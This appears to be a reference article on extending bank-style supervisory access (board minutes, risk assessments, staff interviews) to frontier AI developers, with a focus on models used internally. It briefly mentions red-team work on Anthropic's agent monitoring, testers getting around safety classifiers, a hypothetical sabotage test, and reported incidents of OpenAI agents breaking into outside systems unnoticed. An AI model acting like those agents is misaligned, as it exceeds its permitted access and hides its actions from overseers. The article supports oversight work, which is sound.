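# Supervisory access to AI developers' internal risk assessments, board papers and risk staff

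## What supervisory access means, and why AI developers raise the question

Supervisory access is the ability of public officials to routinely read a company's internal papers and question its people, without first alleging that the company has broken a rule. Banking is the best-known case. The official title of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, which created the US central bank, listed "a more effective supervision of banking" among the law's purposes (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). Bank supervisors today routinely read board minutes, question chief risk officers and review internal audit reports.

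Governments have far less of this access to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted statutes on developers' safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI. The European Union has its own rules. Under these laws, companies publish part of what they know about their models' risks and send officials a little more in confidence.

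Regulation sets the rules for banks. Supervision is the work of finding out how a particular bank handles its risks and pressing it to fix what is wrong. People who write about banks often use the two words interchangeably. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* says both are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk a bank might take or every way of mismanaging it. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, applies the same reasoning to AI, where rigid rules would become outdated even faster.

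### Supervision, investigation, audit and evaluation

Supervision here means continuing oversight of named companies by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. This definition follows Wills, who stresses that supervisors gather information "outside the normal investigatory process". In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) share the work of supervising banks. Their examiners can ask for almost any document that bears on how a bank handles risk. They report upward within their own agency (at the Federal Reserve's regional banks, ultimately to the Board of Governors in Washington) and give their findings to the bank, mostly in confidence.

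Supervisors don't need to suspect wrongdoing to get this access. Regulators must carry out at least one full on-site examination of every bank every 12 months, or every 18 for some smaller ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. An examination is a planned review of a company's records, systems and staff, and it ends in findings that the company must answer. Supervisors also don't have to wait for a breach before acting. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the law lets the Federal Reserve step in when a bank's parent company is about to do something the supervisor considers unsafe.

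An investigation, by contrast, starts because somebody suspects wrongdoing. Enforcement staff or prosecutors demand documents and testimony about the suspected breach, by subpoena if necessary, and report to whoever decides on charges or penalties, often ultimately a court. Their powers can be as extensive as a supervisor's, but they need to know whom to investigate. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find this weakness in a US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would already have to know which companies to look into, and a system used only in-house produces no outward sign.

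External auditors are private firms that check something against criteria fixed in advance. The standard example, also used in Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), is an accounting firm testing whether a company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard. The auditor sees the records it needs to form an opinion, and perhaps little else, and gives that opinion to the company's board and shareholders. According to *Four lines of defence and assurance mapping*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, external auditors know the organisation less well because they see it only once a year, and they concentrate on the accounting systems. Internal audit is a separate job, done by people who work for the company, check its risk management and report to its board.

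Model evaluation tests the AI model itself. The evaluators may be the developer's own staff, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or an outside group such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They receive some form of access to the model, set it tasks and report to the developer that granted the access, and they often publish some of the results. Schuett counts METR's work as auditing, but notes that METR does not see itself as an auditor. Model evaluation provides evidence of how a model behaves under test, but it does not show whether the results reached the directors or whether a manager overrode the safety team that produced them, which a bank supervisor would want to know.

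### The three lines model

Much of what a bank supervisor reads comes from employees whose job is to check other employees. The three lines model is the usual description of how their jobs fit together, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line makes and delivers the company's products and manages the risks that come with them. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first, such as risk officers, compliance staff and security teams. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and answers to the board. The IIA says second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. A board therefore needs reports from both the second line and internal audit. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board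 how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

A regulator is outside all three lines. The IIA lists regulatory agencies among a company's stakeholders, and Schuett groups supervisory authorities with external auditors as a further source of assurance, more independent than internal audit. A paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), gives supervisors and external auditors a specific role in a bank's internal control system. It acknowledges that they are formally outsiders and that poor flows of information between them and the internal auditors could cause new problems. A post on the RENFORCE Blog (2016) also defends giving them such a role.

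The proposal fits badly with how US supervisors understand their job. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, a central theme of the Federal Reserve's strategy is that the firm remains responsible for identifying and managing its risks, while the supervisor makes sure it has strong processes for doing so. A bank that could treat its supervisor as one more line of defence would have less reason to maintain the other three. It seems better to think of the supervisor as a reader of what those three lines produce. Supervisory access is therefore less useful where the lines are missing. Using public information in 2024, Schuett found no sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, although they may have had these under other names.

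### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from reading a company's website to having a desk at its headquarters. The scale below was created for this reference, and regulators do not use it. Most of the AI examples come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Several of the bank examples come from *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum that compares AI with finance and nuclear power.

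1. Published document. Anyone can read it. Banks publish audited financial statements. SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, obliges large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

2. Filed summary. Officials receive a condensed account in confidence. Large banks send their supervisors regular reports, some of them daily, with figures on risk management and internal controls. Under SB 53 developers file a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which later sections call the internal-use summary. The law does not require the underlying evaluation data, as Kwon and Casper note.

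3. Full assessment. Officials receive the company's complete analysis with its reasoning. Among the papers that bank supervisors may review, Wills lists the bank's own risk assessments. The nearest AI equivalent is the Model Report that signatories of the EU Code of Practice give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. Kwon and Casper describe these reports as detailed, but tie them to the moment when a developer places a model on the market.

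4. Underlying records. These are the minutes, test logs, messages and drafts that lie behind an assessment. Financial supervisors can demand virtually any company document. In AI, Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as Charnock and colleagues recount.

5. Interviews with staff and directors. Bank supervisors hold regular meetings with people from board level down to business specialists, and may ask them, in an example that the *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* essay borrows from the New York Fed's economists, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Anthropic answered written and spoken questions from METR in the sabotage review, which is a step in this direction, though well short of regular meetings with directors.

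6. Continuing presence. The same officials follow the same company all year round. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The closest AI case in Charnock and colleagues is that of David Rein, a member of METR's staff, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That was a long visit, after which he left.

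Presence, the sixth sense of access, need not be physical. *Quarles' Conundrum of Bank Supervision*, a commentary by the Regulatory Transparency Project, describes examiners with permanent offices in the headquarters of the larger banks. The OCC does this, but British regulators tend not to. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats the choice as a practical detail, since supervisors can do almost all financial supervision remotely. Continuous supervision gives them knowledge of one firm's systems, habits and key people.

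The scale also measures only what an outsider sees, not whether they have a right to see it. METR reached the fourth and fifth levels because Anthropic agreed to let it, whereas a bank examiner does not need the bank's agreement. A high level of access still leaves room for a company to obscure things. There is far too much material to read in full, so even a bank examiner with a large team relies heavily on what the bank has selected and summarised.

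Officials can have deep technical access to a developer's models without seeing any of its board papers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful use. Government testers found ways around these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment here means the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also offers the model to customers. Kwon and Casper use a narrower definition, counting a system as internally deployed only if it is available "exclusively within the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction because the important questions (how much a model does unsupervised, what controls surround it) are the same whether or not the public can buy access to the model. They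 prefer to call models used only internally "unreleased models", and they grant that these pose a further problem, because outsiders can hardly judge how much harm a thief could do with a model whose capabilities they have never seen.

Charnock and colleagues seem to be right on this point. One of Kwon and Casper's opening examples is Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, working on Anthropic's own codebase. The exclusive definition could still apply if the in-house set-up, with its extra permissions, counts as a separate system. Perhaps Kwon and Casper intend this, but then somebody has to decide when a new set of permissions makes a new system. Charnock and colleagues' definition is narrower in another respect. It covers only "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure, so it would leave out an in-house system that analyses users' behaviour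 to make a product more engaging, which Kwon and Casper include. The broad definition covers both cases.

Internal deployment matters here because outsiders can test a released model but must rely on the company for information about an internal one. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine released models. Internal models get none of this scrutiny, even though, as Kwon and Casper point out, they may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, including the ability to change code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Written reports only partly help. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because published frameworks leave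 a record that regulators can later hold against the company. This looks optimistic, since a record exposes a false statement only if someone eventually sees the facts. Charnock and colleagues also point to a 2026 METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

The rest of this reference examines what access officials and outside evaluators have now, what that access would reveal about a model used only inside a company, and whether governments would be justified in taking more. The last question needs its own answer, because officials might see very little and still have no good case for seeing more. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the fuller version of Wills's argument, says governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, where supervision can, and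 where the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Banking experience bears on all of this, with one large reservation that *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* itself raises. Finance has widely accepted measures of risk, so a bank examiner knows roughly what a good risk file looks like, but AI developers and their critics do not yet agree on how to measure the safety of a model.

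## How bank examiners obtain a bank's internal papers

Congress has given US bank examiners the power to read banks' internal papers. Section 11(a)(1) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve examine "the accounts, books, and affairs" of every bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System at its discretion, and demand any statements and reports it considers necessary. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2023), this authority covers all documents, and staff can use it from their own offices as well as during a visit. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Federal Reserve a similar power to collect information from banks' parent companies.

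A bank can't use a contract to block examiners' access to its internal papers. Federal Reserve policy forbids a bank to promise another party, such as a hedge fund, that it will withhold information from supervisors or warn that party of their requests. The bank can still claim legal privilege over a document, which starts a separate procedure.

Supervisors in the euro area and Britain have comparable powers. A 2013 EU regulation made the European Central Bank a bank supervisor and lets it demand information, examine books and records, and inspect a bank's premises. In Britain, section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators require documents by written notice, and section 166 lets them require a report on the firm from an outside expert.

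### A supervisory year at a large bank

Small banks get a full examination that assesses them as of a single date, while large banks are supervised all year round. Eisenbach and colleagues describe how the New York Fed supervised large banks, drawing on discussions with its supervisors and on internal records up to 2014, so their account predates the changes of 2025 and 2026.

At the start of each year, the team for each firm plans what it will monitor and what it will examine in depth. The senior officer who heads the team works out which risks matter most, given the firm's business lines, strategy and finances. For the largest firms, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews them twice a year. The team does not show the plan to the firm. Staff often have more work than they have time for, and about half of the work covers several firms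 at once, such as the annual review of whether big banks hold enough capital.

Many of the documents the team reads are reports the bank already writes for its own use. These arrive daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and the team also has access to the bank's reporting systems. Papers written for senior managers and directors are especially useful because they show what the decision-makers knew. Team members look mainly for changes since the last report and raise what they find in meetings.

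Each member of the team has regular counterparts at the bank. The senior officer meets the chief executive and directors, financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and risk specialists meet internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Team members often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can indicate a problem.

When an issue needs a closer look, the team can open a formal examination. It sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and requesting information, and writes a "scope" memo listing the questions to answer and the procedures to follow. The examiners then review the material, may test individual transactions, and record their conclusions in internal memos. They present the results to the bank at a close-out meeting and follow up with a written report. This process is slow, and teams often preferred a looser version called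 enhanced continuous monitoring, which can involve the same meetings, data requests and tests. In 2014, the teams at the largest firms spent only about 13% of their time on formal examinations of single firms and about 60% on routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks.

The teams used to do this work inside the bank, in offices it provided. In the decade before 2014 they spent roughly 90% of their hours on site. By 2014 the share was about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently into its own offices. Remote access to banks' systems had made working on site less necessary, and the New York Fed also wanted its analysts to be more independent of the firms they supervised.

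### Findings, ratings and enforcement

If the team finds a weakness, it writes to the bank's board of directors or one of its committees. The usual finding is a matter requiring attention (MRA), which the bank must fix over a reasonable period. A matter requiring immediate attention covers significant and urgent risks, serious breaches of law, or earlier criticism that the bank has neglected. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, both kinds include a deadline and standard wording about what the board "is required to" do. The board must then explain in writing what the bank has done or plans to do.

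Examiners' findings are common, and banks take a long time to resolve them. Eisenbach and colleagues count about 1,340 "matters requiring attention" and 160 of the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention" at the New York Fed's largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014. About half of the matters requiring attention were still open at the end of that period, and the rest had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve.

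Supervisors also rate each bank, usually once a year for the largest firms. US agencies score banks from 1 (best) to 5 on six components, called CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors use judgment to set the overall rating rather than averaging the six scores. Directors and senior managers see the ratings, but the public does not. A poor rating can still raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and restrict mergers and new branches.

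If problems persist, the supervisor can escalate. Informal agreements, such as memoranda of understanding, stay confidential, and the Federal Reserve cannot fine a bank for breaking one. Most formal orders are public and have legal force. A bank that disobeys one may face fines, limits on its growth or an order to sell assets. Supervisors can go straight to a formal order if the problem is serious enough, but the New York Fed's largest firms received only about 20 formal actions in the same four years. Banks may usually have complied before a formal order was needed, or supervisors may have been slow to escalate, and the counts alone don't show which.

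### Why supervisors judge the bank's own risk process

Since the mid-1990s, the Federal Reserve has put more emphasis on how well a bank identifies, measures and limits its own risks. According to its manual, banks can now change their positions so quickly that examiners can't keep up by testing individual loans and trades. A bank's methods for managing risk probably change more slowly than its positions, so what an examiner learns about those methods stays useful for longer.

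Examiners still test the underlying data, but how much they test depends on what they think of the process. At smaller banks they classify each type of risk as high, moderate or low, and carry out the full set of procedures only where the risk is high. If the bank's own loan review is inadequate, they look at a larger sample of loans. They also test more if they believe managers have not been fully candid, have given them false information or have left out something important, which gives managers a practical reason to be frank.

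The weakness of the approach is that a bank can have good procedures and still make bad decisions. The New York Fed drew a related lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, concluding that supervisors had to understand the risks in a firm's business strategy as well as its risk management and controls. When it reorganised its supervisors in 2011, it therefore gave each team specialists in how the firm makes its money, as Eisenbach and colleagues recount.

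### The size of the teams

In 2014 the New York Fed's dedicated teams for the largest firms had between 8 and 21 members, and 12 on average. Other departments also assigned between 2 and 18 specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, to each firm, and 9 on average. Together, about 21 people covered each firm on average, slightly more than the 15 to 20 mentioned earlier.

The head of a team must normally move on within five years, but heads of the teams for the largest firms stayed for about 2.3 years. The New York Fed rotates its staff partly to stop them adopting the bank's point of view, but a short stay leaves less time to learn how a complicated firm works.

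These teams were part of a supervisory staff of about 4,500 across the Federal Reserve in 2015, roughly 50% more than before the financial crisis, according to Lucca and Townsend. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) quotes a memo setting out plans by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, to shrink the supervision division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026. The cuts would come through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures, according to an email to staff seen by Reuters.

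The cut applies to the Board's own division in Washington, but the dedicated teams described above work for a regional Reserve Bank, so the cut is weak evidence of how many people now follow each large bank. Critics still expect it to weaken supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that regulators were "tying supervisors' hands" while reducing their numbers. Former regulators quoted in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* warned that the job losses might make the division less efficient, when Bowman intends to make it more efficient.

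### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US agencies can still read a bank's papers, but they have narrowed what examiners may demand after reading them. In principles released in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a more detailed version, replaced these principles in April 2026.

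Examiners may now issue an MRA on safety grounds only if a weakness, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already done significant harm. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". Significant harm would clearly include a large, sudden outflow of cash or a loss that left the bank below the regulatory threshold for "well capitalized". For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make "supervisory observations", which do not bind the bank. They will normally also use an observation for a serious weakness if the bank found it first and promptly began a reasonable repair. This rewards banks for examining themselves but removes some of the pressure to complete the repair.

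The new principles also require examiners to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, where they used to ask first whether the repair would last. If the repair fails, they must issue a new finding. They now rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the repair, unless the audit function is missing or inadequate or has not done the check. Examiners may conduct reviews that compare several large banks, once a big part of their work, only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. The management score, which the Federal Reserve's manual had given special consideration, may no longer count for more than the other scores in the overall rating.

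Bowman denies that this is a retreat, saying in a Federal Reserve (2025) press release that the approach is "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it. Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press that industry groups praised the first version of the principles and that her predecessor, Michael Barr, criticised it. Barr, who is still a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned against narrower oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

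In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a binding rule with similar limits, which takes effect on November 2. Under the rule, examiners can issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking law or a departure from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances or put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. A departure that has already caused such harm also qualifies. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires that future harm be likely. Damage to reputation does not count unless it affects the bank's finances. The bar for the agencies to act is lower for riskier and more complex banks. The OCC acknowledges in a bulletin to banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that the new standard "narrows the scope" of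 practices that can lead to an MRA.

The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC's rule and relies on guidance instead (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). A later vice chair could therefore reverse the Federal Reserve's changes more easily than the OCC and FDIC could repeal their rule.

Opponents of the rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now neglect their controls to improve their results. In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC replied that critics had not demonstrated the link between weak procedures and later trouble, and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. They added that examiners can still act on a weak procedure if it meets the new test, and cited the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as a reason to focus on financial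 risks. The agencies' appeal to experience is hard to assess because most of that experience is confidential.

The new tests would work poorly for supervising AI developers. They are based on whether a practice threatens the bank's own finances or the deposit insurance fund, which makes some sense because a bank's failure begins with its balance sheet. A dangerous AI model could do most of its harm to people outside the company while the developer stayed profitable. Before any such harm, much of the evidence of the danger would probably be in the kinds of procedures and documentation that US bank examiners must now pay less attention to.

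## Board minutes and meetings with directors, in banks and in AI companies

Board papers are the minutes of the board and its committees, and the reports and presentations that managers send directors before a meeting (the "board pack"). They can show a bank examiner what directors did with the information they received. The Federal Reserve's manual tells examiners to read the minutes of every board meeting since the last examination. Examiners also read a sample board pack, because minutes alone rarely show whether the directors had enough information to decide well.

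### What examiners look for

To test the information that directors receive, examiners collect every report from the latest board meeting and give copies to colleagues examining other parts of the bank. Those colleagues know the facts behind the reports, so they can judge whether each one is accurate, arrived in time and has enough detail for an intelligent decision. The examiners also list any reports that the board needs but doesn't get. An outsider who saw only the directors' reports could do very little of this.

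Examiners also want to know whether directors questioned what managers told them, a practice US regulators call "credible challenge". The OCC's *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019), a handbook for examiners, calls for minutes that show directors knew the relevant facts, deliberated carefully and challenged managers where necessary. Its list of documents for examiners to obtain includes board packs, committee minutes and the bank's internal risk assessments, so an examiner can compare what the board discussed with what the risk staff had written.

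Minutes should record who attended, how each director voted and who abstained. At savings associations owned by shareholders, a director who attends a meeting counts as having agreed to its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director sends a written dissent soon afterwards. This gives directors a personal reason to record their disagreement. Federal Reserve examiners also look for deals between the bank and its directors. If they find one that the minutes don't mention, they ask whether the director concerned stayed out of the vote.

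Finally, examiners find out who has to fix the problems that auditors and regulators have reported, and how the board makes sure they are fixed. The OCC's *Director's Reference Guide to Board Reports and Information* (2020) lists warning signs for directors that are just as useful to examiners, including recurring findings, deadlines that managers move without good reason, and managers who are reluctant to give information to the board, auditors or regulators. The guide also suggests that directors ask whether the business staff, risk managers and internal auditors assess a risk differently. Such differences can be healthy, but the board can weigh them only if it hears about them.

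### Meeting directors and watching them at work

Examiners must also judge whether one person or group dominates the board, which is hard to tell from minutes. US supervisors can form a view when they meet directors. Some European supervisors also attend board meetings as observers.

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has described its method in the most detail. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, after concluding from the financial crisis that it could not tell from figures alone how boards behaved. According to its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, supervisors usually pick one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and reconstruct how the board reached it. They read the minutes and supporting analysis, and ask directors to assess themselves in writing, which some directors found so strange that they referred the supervisors to their CVs.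 They also interview directors about their formal role in the decision and what they actually did.

Late in the process, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks and how often, whose remarks change the discussion, and whether the board approves decisions with hardly any debate, and pay little attention to the subject itself. The bank accepts that one meeting is not enough to support major conclusions. It treats a pattern as established only if several methods point to it, and supervisors from outside the inspection team then challenge the findings.

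The European Central Bank (ECB) also observes board meetings, though apparently less often. Koranyi (2016), in *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns*, reported for Reuters that the ECB's top supervisor had said that year that staff might attend all or part of a board meeting "from time to time". They might also present their own findings to the directors.

De Nederlandsche Bank carried out 52 assessments between 2010 and 2015, mostly of senior management, and found serious problems with board culture at more than half of the boards it assessed. It often chose institutions because it was already worried about them, so the share at a typical bank may well be lower. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Leading by example*, an earlier summary covering about 30 banks, insurers and pension funds, describes chairs who gave their own view before anybody else spoke and informal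 decisions that undermined the formal process.

De Nederlandsche Bank reported in a later review of 19 banks, *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), that most had worked to improve how they made decisions but about half still had problems. Their boards brought in risk and compliance staff too late and left little time for debate with them, and poor meeting papers made it harder for non-executive directors to challenge decisions.

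The ECB found something similar when it reviewed the boards of 20 banks, partly by attending meetings. *Effective management bodies* (Elderson, 2023) reports that at 55% of them, executives attended every meeting of the committees and control functions that were supposed to give an independent view. At some banks, the head of the committee that vets new managers simply approved an appointment after a call from the chief executive. Both problems could easily be absent from the minutes, since a list of attendees doesn't show who kept quiet because an executive was present.

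This evidence does not prove that watching boards prevents bank failures. De Nederlandsche Bank says that most of the institutions with risky behaviour took decisive steps to change it and that some directors lost their jobs, but it is assessing its own work. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026), the ECB's Frank Elderson calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble at a bank. US agencies took nearly the opposite view in their 2026 rule (see the previous section). The ECB has also softened its approach to guidance. After receiving more than 1,000 comments on a draft guide to governance and risk culture, it decided to publish a report on good practices instead, planned for early 2027.

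### Who oversees catastrophic risk at four AI developers

A supervisor who wanted to read an AI developer's board papers would first have to find out which body receives them. Directors can normally overrule managers, so any developer's board could probably stop a dangerous project if it heard about the danger in time, but developers differ in whether anyone has to tell the board.

**OpenAI's** Safety and Security Committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, which develops the models. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist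 Zico Kolter, said its work went well beyond existential risks and covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this arrangement in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2025), still described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan, partly because the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) later described the duty to consider only the mission as the most important of the 20 concessions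 the attorneys general obtained.

The nonprofit also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board, according to the terms reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This makes the committee more independent but puts its chair further from the company's decisions. Observer seats can bring committee members closer to those decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

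The committee's clearest powers concern releases. OpenAI also gave it oversight of the processes that guide model development, which could cover internal use, but the 2024 statement included no promise of a briefing before staff start using a new model widely. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", and he doesn't ask outsiders to be reassured by his presence.

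Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Under the scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a more capable model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the underlying capability report with the board and the trust, but the policy did not require the directors' approval. The trust's main power is electing directors, which is a slow way to stop a particular model.

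**Google DeepMind** belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under its February 2025 safety framework, internal councils of managers and specialists, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, reviewed plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework did not require each plan to go to Alphabet's directors.

**Meta**'s framework of the same month was similar. It let a "leadership team" approve a model, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards, and it did not give the decision to a board committee either. All three companies may have changed these arrangements since, so a supervisor would need the current rules before asking for any papers.

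### An example: a new model for internal use

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to give it to all its engineers and researchers. The model would write code and could start training runs without a person approving each one. A board committee meets to decide whether to allow this. The company and meeting are invented, but the committee's papers are roughly what someone using a bank examiner's methods would expect.

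- A proposal from managers, stating who will use the model, on which systems and with what permissions, and what would make the company withdraw it.
- The full risk assessment with a short summary, including any tests that staff skipped or did not finish.
- A separate opinion from the head of the safety team, which the managers who want the model have not edited.
- A report from internal audit, or whoever does that job, on whether the monitoring and access controls work.
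- A list of incidents with earlier internal models and of problems still open, each with a named owner and its original deadline.
- After the meeting, minutes that record the questions, the answers, the votes and any conditions.

A supervisor would then ask five questions.

1. When did wide use begin? Usage logs would show whether hundreds of people already had the model before the committee approved it.
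2. Did the directors know what the staff knew? The supervisor would compare the summary in the pack with the full assessment and the test results, and check when the directors received them.
3. Did the research managers, the safety team and internal audit disagree about the risk, and did the directors hear about it?
4. What did the directors challenge, and did anyone dissent? A useful answer would name something that changed because a director asked about it.
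5. What happened to the conditions and unresolved problems from the last such decision?

The answers help to show where the process failed. The safety team might have written that it had not finished testing whether the model would sabotage code, while the summary in the board pack said that testing had raised no serious concerns. The fault would lie with whoever wrote the summary, and the directors would have decided in good faith on bad information. If the warning was in the pack and no director asked about it, the supervisor's concern would be the board. The published framework and the final decision would look the same in both cases.

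Board packs are especially vulnerable to the first kind of failure because they have to be short. The OCC's guide advises managers to highlight important measures and trends rather than raw data or highly technical detail. This advice suits AI developers less well because they lack banking's accepted measures of risk, so more depends on the judgment of whoever writes the summary.

### Objections to relying on board papers

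One objection to supervisors reading board minutes is that directors and their lawyers will write them with the examiner in mind. They also have to consider shareholders, who may obtain the minutes in a lawsuit, as the OCC warns in its handbook. The handbook leaves the level of detail to the board, and a secretary can record almost any meeting with the words "a full discussion followed" and not describe what was said.

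Supervisors check the accuracy of minutes by comparing them with the board pack, the risk staff's drafts and separate interviews with several directors, which are much harder to keep consistent with a false account. Sitting in on a meeting also helps, although directors may behave better when observed. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the Dutch insurer Aegon, told a magazine that an observed board meeting felt "totally normal" within minutes, but he ran a supervised company and was speaking publicly, so this is fairly weak evidence. Even flattering minutes have some value, because a director who has approved a record of being warned about a risk can hardly claim later not to have known about it.

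AI developers' existing board minutes may be more candid than banks', because no supervisor reads them now. Some of that candour would probably disappear once regular access began. A new supervisor would therefore learn most from papers written before the power of access existed, if the law let it request them.

A more serious objection is that important decisions may never reach the board. The Dutch findings on informal decisions suggest that this happens even in banks. It seems more likely at an AI developer, where wide internal use could begin as a small trial and grow without a formal decision. Directors also can't discuss what the staff have missed. Raj mentions incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing, so board papers could not have warned the directors at the time.

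A missing board paper can itself be a finding. Federal Reserve examiners list the areas that no board committee monitors, and committees with a significant role in running the bank must keep minutes to the same standard as the full board. An AI supervisor could likewise start from a list of the models in internal use and ask who approved each one. If a group of executives had approved a model, the supervisor would ask for that group's papers. This works only if officials can get an accurate list of models, for which they need the company's technical records as well as its board papers.

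The board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, oversees a very large business and might spend only minutes on one internal model, while the managers who know the details sit on lower-level councils. Financial regulators have faced this problem in groups whose parent company makes the decisions. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the European Securities and Markets Authority says that a subsidiary's board cannot be a mere formality and must intervene if the group's strategy conflicts with the subsidiary's regulatory obligations.

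That solution depends on the subsidiary having legal duties and directors who answer for them. A council of managers can't easily fill this role, because its members usually work for the people whose plans they review. A more practical rule would require each developer to name the body that decides on internal use, and to give the supervisor that body's papers as well as anything it sends to the parent's board. The supervisor could then see the actual debate and how much of it reached the directors.

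### What regulators can read now

No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to give a regulator routine access to a developer's board papers. The EU Code of Practice has signatories allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers a board committee. Measures like these may improve board papers, but they don't give officials a standing right to read them.

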